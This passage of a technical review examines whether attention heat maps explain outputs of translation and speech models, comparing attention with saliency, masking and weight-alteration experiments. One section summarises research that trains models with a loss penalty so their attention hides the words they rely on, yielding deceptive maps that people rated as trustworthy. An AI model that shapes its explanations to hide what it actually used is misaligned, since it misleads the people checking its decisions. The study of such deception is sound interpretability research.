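| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention with SmoothGrad's noise | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient size | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient size with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Word saliency | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Word saliency with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

Word saliency with SmoothGrad beat attention by 11 to 17 points. For the convolutional model, it also slightly beat fast-align, which had an AER of 28.4. The models had therefore learned which source words correspond to which output words, even where their attention peaked elsewhere.

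Word saliency and smoothing (adding noise and averaging) both contribute to the gain. Smoothing alone does not explain it, because smoothing made attention worse in all three models here, though it helped in a few other cases, such as the English–French Transformer. Without smoothing, word saliency was worse than attention for the LSTM and much worse for the Transformer. In the Transformer, the German "wir" had very low saliency for "we" until the researchers added noise, which made its saliency the highest.

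The Transformer result is weaker evidence against attention than it looks. Ding and colleagues averaged the attention heads in the final layer, which is often a poor layer for alignment. SHIFT-ATT got much better alignments from another German–English Transformer by reading a lower layer one step later, so attention weights can contain more alignment information than a peak in the last layer shows. Ding and colleagues also chose the SmoothGrad settings by testing them on this Transformer with 30 of the test sentences, which may have raised SmoothGrad's score slightly.

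A reference translation can contain words the model would never have produced, so the researchers also scored the models' own translations, using automatic aligners to supply the reference links. With saliency, the AER fell from 27.4 to 13.7 for the convolutional model, from 33.6 to 20.5 for the LSTM and from 50.2 to 26.6 for the Transformer. The advantage of saliency therefore doesn't depend on forcing the models to produce the reference translation, although automatic links are less reliable than human ones.

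### Removing one source word at a time

A gradient only approximates the effect of removing a word. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, measure the effect directly. They replace the embedding of source word $x_j$ with zeros and record how far the probability of output word $y_i$ falls:

$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)})$$

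Here $y_{<i}$ is the output so far and $x_{(j,0)}$ is the source with word $j$ blanked out. Replacing $x_j$ with 50 random words in turn and averaging the results gave an AER of 41.73 for Chinese to English. Using a single zero embedding takes less computation and gave almost the same AER, 41.77.

In six-layer Transformers, this masking method aligned words better than attention in any layer. For Chinese to English, the best attention layer had an AER of 45.2. For German to English, masking had an AER of 42.8 and the best attention layer had 54.0, slightly worse than the 53.0 from a simple table of which words tend to occur together in the training data.

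The top layer had an AER of 92 for Chinese and 94 for German. Such high error rates suggest attention that is consistently in the wrong place, and are hard to reconcile with other studies that found good alignments in layer five of six. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern of good middle layers and very poor upper ones when they read attention one step late. Part of the failure could therefore come from matching the attention rows to the wrong output words, though Li and colleagues do not test this.

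### Words that depend on the earlier output

Some output words hardly depend on the source. Li and colleagues identify them by blanking out each source word and each earlier output word. They class an output word as source-driven if its probability falls most when a source word is blanked out, and as prefix-driven otherwise. About 30% of the words were prefix-driven.

| Alignment method | Output words | AER, Chinese to English | AER, German to English |
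| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | Source-driven | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| Masking | Prefix-driven | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| fast-align | Source-driven | 31.0 | 22.6 |
| fast-align | Prefix-driven | 50.8 | 38.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that translation models align words less well than statistical aligners because of prefix-driven words. The Chinese results support this, because masking aligns source-driven words nearly as well as fast-align does. The German results support it only partly, because masking is 11 points worse than fast-align even on those words. Prefix-driven words are also harder for fast-align, which doesn't use the translation model, so some of them probably have no clear counterpart in the source.

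A misplaced attention peak may not matter when the model predicts a word mainly from the target words before it. In the translation "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", the source word with the most influence on "a" was the Chinese for "navigator", but the model relied more on the preceding "is". No source word would explain "a" well, but softmax attention weights must still sum to one across the source words.

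Misplaced dependence is more worrying for source-driven words. When masking pointed to the wrong source word, the Chinese–English model's first choice differed from the reference word 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.3% when it pointed to the right one. For prefix-driven words the difference was smaller, 44.0% against 32.9%. These are correlations, and difficult words could cause both kinds of error. The figures also concern the source word found by masking, so they don't show that a misplaced attention peak is equally worrying.

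The best evidence for masking comes from a test in which people aligned the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences. Masking had an alignment error rate (AER) of 20.4, better than fast-align's 25.2. When the model generates the translation itself, the source words it depends on are mostly the ones a human annotator would pick.

### Nouns, verbs and ambiguous words

How well attention matches alignment also depends on the part of speech. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, by Ghader and Monz, measured this in recurrent German–English models trained on 4.2 million sentence pairs. Overall, 54% of the attention weight was on the source words that human annotators had linked to the output word. The share was 73% for numerals, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles.

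For verbs, much of the remaining weight was on words that could plausibly help. Adverbs and negation received 16% of it, and auxiliaries, subjects and objects 9% each. The mismatch between attention and alignment was almost twice as large for verbs as for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs better. Ghader and Monz conclude that attending to other words helps the model predict verbs, and that training attention to match alignments could remove this information.

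That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Verbs may be easier to predict because the preceding output narrows the choice, regardless of the attention weights. Punctuation also received 14% of the remaining weight for verbs and 16% for nouns, which looks more like an attention sink than useful context. To show that the subject helped the model choose a verb, one would have to remove the subject and see whether the verb became less probable.

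Ghader and Monz compared a model whose attention could use information from the previous attention step with one whose attention could not. The first had a lower alignment error rate (37% against 60%) and a higher BLEU score on the hand-aligned sentences (27.2 against 23.9). Across kinds of word, however, better alignment did not go with better translation.

If attention gathered all the context a word needs, it should spread out most for ambiguous words. German "Stelle", for example, can mean a job or a spot, and a model needs other words in the sentence to decide. *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (2018) tested this on 84 senses of ambiguous German nouns and found no such spread. In a recurrent model, the average weight on the noun itself was 0.63 for ambiguous nouns and 0.62 for all nouns. In a Transformer, it was 0.74 and 0.69. (The Transformer figures use the largest weight from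 any head, so they overstate how concentrated a typical head is.)

The models nevertheless translated 76% and 82% of the ambiguous nouns correctly. The study infers that the encoder had already added the necessary context to the noun's encoder state. If so, even a peak on the expected word doesn't show all the information the model used. For example, an attention map could peak exactly where expected, on "Stelle", without showing which word ruled out "spot" as a translation.

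### Can the chosen words reproduce the model's output?

Alignment scores reward an explanation for agreeing with people, whatever the model did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, propose a test that needs no human alignments:

1. Use an explanation method to pick the most important source word and the most important earlier output word for each prediction.
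2. Train a new, separate model to guess the translation model's next word from those two words alone.
3. Measure the new model's perplexity on test sentences. A perplexity of 5 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

A good explanation should pick words that make the translation model's choice easy to guess. The next table compares four methods on large Transformers and lists the alignment error rate (AER) of each.

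| Explanation method | Perplexity, German to English | AER | Perplexity, Chinese to English | AER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 5.4 | 34.1 | 7.7 | 32.7 |
| Gradient size | 15.1 | 48.1 | 16.5 | 49.3 |
| Attention | 17.0 | 48.7 | 27.3 | 42.1 |
| Gradient times embedding | over 190 | 73.5 | over 260 | 79.2 |

Masking was best on both measures. Attention came third on perplexity, well behind the top two methods but far ahead of gradient times embedding, which is Ding and colleagues' word saliency without SmoothGrad. They had already found that this version fails on Transformers, so the result is not evidence against their complete method.

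The two measures rank attention and gradient size differently for Chinese to English. Attention matches human alignments better, but the words picked by gradient size predict the model's output better. A method can therefore agree more with human alignments and still be a worse guide to which words the model uses. AER also skips output words that have no human link, such as "as a result of" in one example. These unlinked words made up 5–9% of the words in the three test sets.

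This test is strict because the new model receives only the words at the peaks, not their encoder states. If attention peaks on "hat" because its state contains what the decoder needs from "gelesen", the new model receives only "hat" and will probably predict badly. The test therefore shows whether the word at the peak is informative, as someone reading a heat map assumes, but not whether the encoder state there is.

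### Attention and saliency in speech models

In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison for speech. They studied three models with Transformer decoders and Conformer encoders, which combine self-attention with convolutions. The smallest has 125 million parameters, was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech, and transcribes English. The other two have 474 and 878 million parameters, were trained on more than 150,000 hours, and transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test set is about nine hours of recordings from the European Parliament.

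The models receive a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each time and frequency. To find out which parts of it matter, Papi and colleagues use a method called SPES:

1. Group neighbouring points of the spectrogram with similar energy into small clusters.
2. Set each cluster to zero with a probability of 0.5.
3. Run the model on the damaged spectrogram, keeping the earlier output words the same.
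4. For each output token, measure the KL divergence between the model's original probabilities for the whole vocabulary and its new ones.
5. Repeat this 20,000 times and combine the divergences into a saliency score for every point.

This comparison is fairer to attention in one way than a comparison with word saliency. Step 4 uses the whole probability distribution, so the saliency map describes what the model depended on before it chose a word, which is also when it computes its attention weights.

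Attention has no frequency dimension, and each encoder state covers about 40 milliseconds. The researchers therefore reduced each saliency map to one score per encoder state by taking the highest score in that stretch of time. They also removed the start and end tokens and rescaled the attention weights to limit the influence of attention sinks. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and the saliency scores, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

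In the smallest model, the correlation between attention and the saliency map was 0.11 in the first decoder layer and 0.59 in the sixth, after averaging the heads in each. The best single head reached 0.52, and averaging all the heads in all the layers gave 0.58. Averaging brought attention closer to the saliency map here, perhaps because different heads respond to different parts of a word, but it can also hide a shift or create a false peak.

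The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 across the models, languages and tasks. Papi and colleagues describe this as attention accounting for about 50% of the input's relevance.

### What "50% of the relevance" means

The percentage is the correlation multiplied by 100, so 50% does not mean that attention found half of the important sounds or was right half the time. The usual way to turn a correlation into a share is to square it. By that measure, a straight-line relationship with attention accounts for 24–40% of the variation in the saliency scores.

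Even the squared figure says nothing about what kind of mistake attention makes. Suppose that each word in a long recording depends equally on four successive encoder states and on no others. Each of the following patterns would give a correlation of about 0.5:

| Attention pattern | Fault |
| --- | --- |
| Equal weight on the correct four states for half the words, and on four unrelated states for the rest | Often in the wrong place |
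| All the weight on one of the four correct states for every word | Too narrow |
| Equal weight on four states, starting two states late, for every word | Shifted |

The first pattern would be serious, but the second may be harmless. It resembles the narrow peaks that Palaskar and Metze found in a recogniser that transcribed perfectly. Papi and colleagues' correlations don't distinguish the two patterns, so a histogram of peak offsets would be useful.

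The correlation also depends on how the researchers reduce the saliency map. On development data, the smallest model had a correlation of 0.57 when they took the highest saliency score in each stretch of time, but 0.46 when they took the average. Taking the highest score was well justified because it also did better in a separate test of explanation quality, but the 0.11 difference is a reason not to treat "half" as a precise figure.

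That separate test, called deletion, may be easier to interpret. It removes the parts of the recording that an explanation ranks highest, 5% at a time, and measures how quickly the transcription gets worse. A higher score means the model relied more on the parts the explanation ranked highest. For the smallest model, attention scored 41.2, the saliency map reduced to time alone scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3.

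Attention scored 41.2 and the saliency map 91.3, a gap that Papi and colleagues treat as further evidence that attention is a weak explanation. Most of the gap, though, 38.4 of the 50.1 points, comes from the saliency map's frequency detail, which attention never had. Attention scored about 12 points lower than the saliency map without that detail. It is hard to judge how large that difference is without a score for removing random parts of the recording.

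### How much of the gap is context mixing?

If context mixing in the encoder were the only problem, attention should agree almost perfectly with saliency scores for the encoder states themselves. To test this, Papi and colleagues set whole encoder states to zero at random, again 20,000 times, and measured the effect on the output.

The correlations rose by 0.03 to 0.18 over the input correlations, with the largest increase for the smallest model. They still reached only 0.52 to 0.75, or 27% to 56% when squared. In every case, the remaining gap to a perfect correlation was larger than the increase.

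Context mixing is therefore probably part of the explanation, but not most of it. The increase doesn't measure context mixing alone, because the two saliency maps were also made differently. The first comes from masking small clusters of sound, and the second from deleting whole states. The masking probabilities also differ, and only the first map had to be reduced from two dimensions to one. Some of the increase could come from the second map being closer in form to attention.

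Differences in the length of the value vectors are one likely cause of the rest of the gap, which mixing in the encoder can't explain. Another is averaging over heads and layers, which gives them all equal weight regardless of their effect on the output. Errors in the saliency maps would also lower the correlation, even if attention were a perfect explanation. The study doesn't separate these causes.

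Attention weights are much faster to obtain than saliency maps. For the largest model, transcribing the test recordings and saving the attention weights took between 3 and 6.5 minutes, while computing the saliency maps took 6 to 8 days. Papi and colleagues recommend attention as a quick additional clue, and suggest averaging it over heads and layers for tasks such as estimating when each word was spoken. That seems sensible where an error of a few frames does little harm. These results are less relevant to a one-word shift in translation, because a shift of one encoder state in speech is only 40 milliseconds and would usually leave the peak within the same word.

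### Imperfect standards

Human alignments and saliency scores are both imperfect standards for judging attention. An alignment records which words are translations of each other, not which words a particular model used. An explanation is plausible if it matches human expectations and faithful if it reports what the output depended on. AER measures plausibility and is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to compare saliency methods because the links are too ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

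*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) later ran such a test on language models. When a model correctly predicts a singular or plural verb, the saliency method passes if its highest-scoring noun has the same number. On newspaper text, plain gradients passed 55% of the time for a Transformer, about as often as random scores would. SmoothGrad passed 84% of the time, and integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, passed 73%. For an LSTM, integrated gradients did better than SmoothGrad, at 82% to 78%. The best method therefore depends on the model, and when attention disagrees with one saliency method, the saliency method could be wrong.

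Saliency methods also disagree with one another about the same prediction. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that part of this disagreement comes from measuring agreement with rank correlation. Most input words have scores near zero, and their order is largely arbitrary but still affects the rank correlation. They recommend the Pearson correlation instead, which Papi and colleagues use for the same reason. Even with this measure, Jukić and colleagues found very low agreement on examples that a model learns easily.

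How attention compares with other methods can also depend on the model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave student models maps from a teacher, including attention maps and maps made by value zeroing, which removes one token's value vector and measures how much another token's representation changes. When they multiplied the German–English student's encoder attention scores by the maps, the two methods did equally well with one teacher, but with another, mBART, value zeroing gave a BLEU score of 51.4 and attention 39.0. The researchers note that mBART's attention puts high weights on the last source token, so its maps probably contained less information about the other words.

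Agreement between methods is reassuring mainly when the methods could fail in different ways. Masking and gradients both estimate what happens when an input word changes, so they share some weaknesses. For example, if two source words carry the same information, removing either one may change little, so both can look unimportant. Masking can also give the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. None of these methods tests whether altering the attention weights themselves would change the output.

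## Whether attention explains an output word

Altering the attention weights is the most direct way to test what a heat map seems to show, that a model produced an output word because of the source word at the peak. That reading depends on four premises:

1. A large weight means a large contribution from that encoder state.
2. The state stands for the word at its position.
3. The weighted sum of the states determines the output word.
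4. Different weights would have given a different output word.

### How the two patterns break the argument

An attention sink whose value vector is close to zero contributes little, even when its weight is large. Other narrow peaks can contribute a lot, such as a peak on a broadcasting sink or on a speech frame whose state represents a whole word.

Adjacent-peak attention is a problem mainly for the assumption that a state represents its own word. If the state at "hat" (has) contains what the decoder needs from "gelesen" (read), the decoder is attending to a useful state, but the peak is labelled with the wrong word. In a step shift, the state may represent its own word well, but the reader has matched it with the wrong output word.

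When attention is narrow, the output must depend on more than the weighted sum. In the narrow matrix from the earlier example, the weighted sum is identical at every step, yet the model produces four different words, so the differences must come from the decoder state. Even with normal attention, about 30% of the output words that Li, Li and colleagues studied depended more on the earlier output than on any source word.

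The remaining premise is about what would have happened with other weights, so researchers have tested it by changing them.

### Changing the weights in text classifiers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, very different attention weights should change the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the model's own but change a classifier's prediction by at most 0.01.

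In one negative film review, attention peaked on "waste", and the model's output was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. With adversarial weights that peaked on "was" instead, the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are strong evidence. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output.

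They also compared attention with gradients. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with a recurrent encoder, but about 0.65 with an encoder that processed each word separately. This is consistent with context mixing causing much of the disagreement.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a lower standard, asking only whether the weights identify the most important encoder states, whatever those states contain. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier chose a different class. In a recurrent model that attends to whole sentences, removing this weight changed the class for only about 9% of questions from Yahoo Answers and 14% of film reviews. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

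Classifiers with recurrent encoders often changed their decision only after a large share of the states was removed. Decisions changed much sooner when each state had information only from words up to two positions away, and sooner still without an encoder. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many states, and they connect this with the off-by-one attention that Koehn and Knowles reported.

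### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that attention weights can't be chosen freely, because a model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, so there may be no trained model that produces them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be unique. If two sentences in a review each justify a negative verdict, pointing to one of them is still informative.

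For a fairer test, they trained whole models to reproduce the original model's predictions with very different attention. The trained models did so, although their attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested it could. On film reviews, one such model had an F-score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model.

They then used the attention weights to guide a simple classifier that reads each word without context. Its F-score on film reviews was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights and 0.700 with an adversarial model's. The ordinary model's weights therefore contain information about which words matter, though this doesn't prove that the model relied on those words for a particular prediction.

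Some of the classifiers did almost as well without learned attention weights. On news topics, setting all the weights equal lowered the F-score only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and conclude that such tasks are poor tests of whether attention explains an output.

### Translation needs its attention weights

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) made the same changes to recurrent models for classification and translation. The table gives accuracy on film reviews and BLEU on English–German image captions.

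| Attention weights | Film reviews | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 90.7 | 31.3 |
| Uniform in training and testing | 89.9 | 20.9 |
| Uniform in testing only | 84.4 | 1.9 |
| Shuffled in testing only | 85.6 | 1.6 |

They attribute the difference to what the attention score depends on. In these classifiers, the score depends only on the text, so attention acts as a gate that scales each word's contribution. In translation, it also depends on the decoder state, so the model can select different words at different steps.

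These results are good evidence that the classifier findings don't carry over directly to translation. They are weaker evidence about heat maps, because a model whose attention always peaked one word too far right would also translate badly with shuffled weights. Errors also accumulate, because each wrong word becomes the decoder's next input. To find out what the weights contribute to a particular word, researchers have to change them at one step only.

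### Changing the weights for one output word

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether attention explains an output word in a German–English recurrent model. They kept the earlier output fixed, altered the attention weights at one step, and checked whether the model still chose the same word. For example, the model produced "accessible" with its attention on "verfügbar" (accessible), and still produced it when they moved the peak to "alle" (everyone) and left no weight on "verfügbar".

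The table shows how often the output word stayed the same. Function words here include punctuation and the end token, as well as words such as "the" and "of".

| Weights at that step | Function words kept | Content words kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled, with the peak moved | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
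| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Final encoder state only | 20% | 2% |
| State at the peak only | 71% | 83% |
| Peak unchanged, other weights made equal | 86% | 86% |

Function words made up 68% of the output (the 68% in the table is a separate figure), so about 53% of all output words stayed the same under at least one of the three main changes to the attention weights. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's decisions. They also note that the preservation rates of 68% and 21% are lower bounds, because other weights might have preserved more words.

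However, these figures overstate the case against attention in one respect, because uniform weights have no peak and so don't point to a competing explanation. Removing the largest weight tests the peak more directly, and it left 52% of function words and 15% of content words unchanged.

The results for content words are fairly favourable to attention. The encoder state at the peak was enough by itself to produce 83% of them, and removing its weight changed 85% of them. The peak can therefore often be trusted to show which encoder state a noun came from, even if the label under it is misleading.

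### Why content words depend more on the weights

Moradi and colleagues attribute this to function words depending more on the earlier output and content words more on the source. The content words that survived most often support this explanation. "Bit" survived 88% of the time and "course" 87%, probably because phrases such as "a little bit" and "of course" make them easy to predict. As with attention to sinks, predictability may therefore matter more than the type of word.

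Function words still depend on the source. When Moradi and colleagues set all the attention weights to zero, commas were the only output words that did not change. A rough average of the encoder states was enough to produce about half the function words, while most content words needed a particular state. Content words may also be easier to change because the model usually has many nouns to choose from but only a few prepositions.

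The model still produced the end token in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues suggest that this token depends on hidden units, identified in earlier research, that track the length of the translation. An attention map is therefore a poor guide to why a translation stopped too early.

### Can training make the weights matter more?

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned these tests into a score, the share of output words that change under all three alterations: shuffling the weights, making them uniform and removing the largest. For German to English, the score was 76% for content words and 32% for function words. By part of speech, it ranged from 13% for particles to 84% for numerals. Ghader and Monz had found that attention agreed with human alignments best for numerals and worst for particles, so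 the words with the most reliable attention peaks may also depend most on those peaks.

The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it when altered weights made its original word less probable. The scores rose to 89% and 86%, and translation improved slightly. They also tried penalising high entropy, which halved the attention's entropy but left the scores at 76% and 33%, so sharp attention is not evidence that an output word depended on the peak.

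A higher score means that the model depends more on its attention weights, but it doesn't guarantee a more accurate heat map. A model whose attention is consistently shifted by one word could score 100%.

### When altered weights give a misleading answer

If attention for the output word "read" peaks on "hat", removing that weight would probably change the output. That change would show that the encoder state at "hat" mattered, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the word "hat" explains "read".

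Removing attention to a sink can also change the output even if the sink contributed almost nothing, because the other words then receive its weight. The sink can therefore seem more important than it is. If two states contain the same information, removing either one may leave the output unchanged, so a state can also seem less important than it is.

A further problem is that a model may be tested with attention weights unlike those it was trained with. In Vashishth and colleagues' translation experiment, uniform weights reduced BLEU to 1.9 when introduced at test time, but only to 20.9 when the model had been trained with them. A large part of the drop therefore came from the mismatch between training and testing.

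*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a specified set of changes to the model and the model was trained to handle those changes. By this standard, most of the 2019 experiments are weak evidence for or against attention as an explanation. Moradi and colleagues' 2021 model comes closer to meeting the standard because it was trained with altered weights.

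Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argue that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while holding everything else in the network constant. That requirement seems too strict for the single-step experiments, which hold the source, the encoder states and the earlier output constant. The more serious problem with these experiments is that the model might never produce the altered weights itself.

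### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoid that difficulty by training models that produce misleading weights themselves. They choose a set of forbidden words and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in F} \alpha_j\Big)$$

Here $F$ is the set of forbidden positions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For translation, the forbidden word at each step is the source word that fast-align links to the output word. With $\lambda = 1$, the average penalty in the earlier example would be 1.61 for the correct matrix, 0.44 for the narrow one and 0.05 for the shifted one. The penalty therefore favours both patterns of degenerate attention over correct attention.

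The next table shows results for reversing a sequence and for translating English image captions into German. "Weight" is the share of attention on the matching source word.

| Model | Reversal accuracy | Weight | Translation BLEU | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attention | 100% | 94.1% | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | 100% | 27.6% | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 1) | 99.8% | 0.01% | 20.6 | 1.1% |
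| Uniform attention | 88.1% | 4.7% | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| No attention | 84.1% | 0% | 14.9 | 0% |

In some of the penalised models, the attention peaks were one or two positions from the correct word, and in others, all the attention was on the first encoder state. Models for the same task differed only in their random starting points. This is probably the clearest demonstration that models can produce nearly perfect output with either pattern on a task where the correct source word is known.

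The translation result is less striking. Almost completely hiding the aligned words lowered the BLEU score by 3.8 points, and the ordinary model put only 20.6% of its attention on them. That is close to the 16.0% in Koehn and Knowles's German–English model, so this model's attention may already have been displaced or diffuse.

Pruthi and colleagues also studied how the models did this, using classifiers that identify gender from pronouns. They trained a recurrent classifier to put little attention weight on the pronouns, then set the remaining weight to zero. The classifier still labelled more than 99% of texts correctly, so the encoder had passed the information to neighbouring states. A model without an encoder cannot pass information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the weight was set to zero. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so a tiny weight on them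 had been enough.

The researchers then showed three graduate students attention maps from models that used gender to predict whether a person was a physician or a surgeon. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary maps, and none when they saw deceptive ones. They rated the deceptive maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

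Maps made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored only 1.00, because most of the weight was on one uninformative word. The study is very small, but it suggests that people notice narrow attention on an irrelevant word more easily than attention moved to a plausible one. It doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such deception.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A deceptive attention map that people trust is plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes confusing the two as dangerous, especially where an explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that pursuing plausibility for its own sake is an ethical issue, because it can mean persuading people regardless of what the model did.

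Adjacent-peak attention can be implausible as an alignment yet faithful in showing which encoder state the decoder used. A neat diagonal can be plausible but misleading, as in the small networks of Aitken and colleagues, where attention depended on position and not on the letters. Training attention to match human alignments therefore does not necessarily make it more faithful.

Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter partly about which property an explanation needs. The fact that other weights could give the same prediction matters little if an explanation only has to be plausible. It matters more if the explanation has to be faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious. Faithfulness is more useful than plausibility for finding the cause of a translation error.

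### Why not use saliency instead?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) think most of this debate is unnecessary. People who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most, which saliency methods are designed to estimate. Saliency covers the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one point within it, after the encoder has combined information from different words. Researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, so they might as well use the gradients. Computing a gradient takes one line of code, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention.

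This is persuasive for the goal they describe, but the argument from convenience is weaker for translation, because the methods that clearly beat attention there, masking and word saliency with SmoothGrad, both require running the model many times.

Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge that saliency has limits. For example, a score for each word doesn't show how words act together. They still think attention is worth studying to understand what it does inside a model, and accept that it may help other users. In one study they describe, attention trained on human explanations helped people complete a task faster.

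Attention can also be useful alongside saliency because it weights encoder states, while saliency measures the influence of source words. If attention peaks on "hat" and saliency on "gelesen", the encoder may have moved information from "gelesen" into the encoder state at "hat".

### Recent work on large language models

The same question has come up for large language models, which have no word alignment to compare attention with. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model that sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 both times. These averages over heads and layers therefore didn't distinguish failures from successes, although they could hide a difference in one head. The paper describes attention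 weights as a "routing" signal and not a direct indicator of the information a model uses.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies altered-attention tests to language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. It first confirms that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention weight, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had not moved the attention.

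Other recent work tests explanations by removing parts of the input. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as a partial explanation and checks it by deleting the sentences with the most attention weight. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also deletes sentences, to compare attribution graphs with five existing ways of scoring the input. The graphs did better in all 80 comparisons in its main results. Deletion tests come closer to showing what a reader of a heat map wants to know because they change the text itself, but they too can give a model unfamiliar input.

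### Checks before trusting one heat map

The following checks are roughly in order of effort. Each can reveal a failure that a single heat map would hide.

| Check | Failure it would catch |
| --- | --- |
| Find out whether the row labels are the decoder's inputs or outputs, and which heads and layers the map combines | A shift created by the plotting code, or a peak that no head produced |
| Compare the peak with the source of the previous and next output words | A step shift |
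| Plot the signed peak offsets for many sentences | Narrow attention or a consistent shift that one sentence doesn't make clear |
| Multiply each weight by the length of its value vector | A sink that contributes very little |
| Remove the source word at the peak, then its neighbours, one at a time | A state that mainly carries another word's information |
| Blank out the earlier output words, one at a time | An output word that the model predicted mainly from its own output |
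| Change the weights at that step and keep everything else fixed | An output word that doesn't depend on where attention peaks |
| Find out what the training rewarded, and retrain from another random start if possible | Deliberately misleading attention, or a pattern specific to one training run |

If there is time for only one check on a surprising output word, removing source words is probably the best choice, because it directly tests the words shown on the attention map. If the output word doesn't change, it is worth removing the peak word and its neighbours together, in case they carry the same information.
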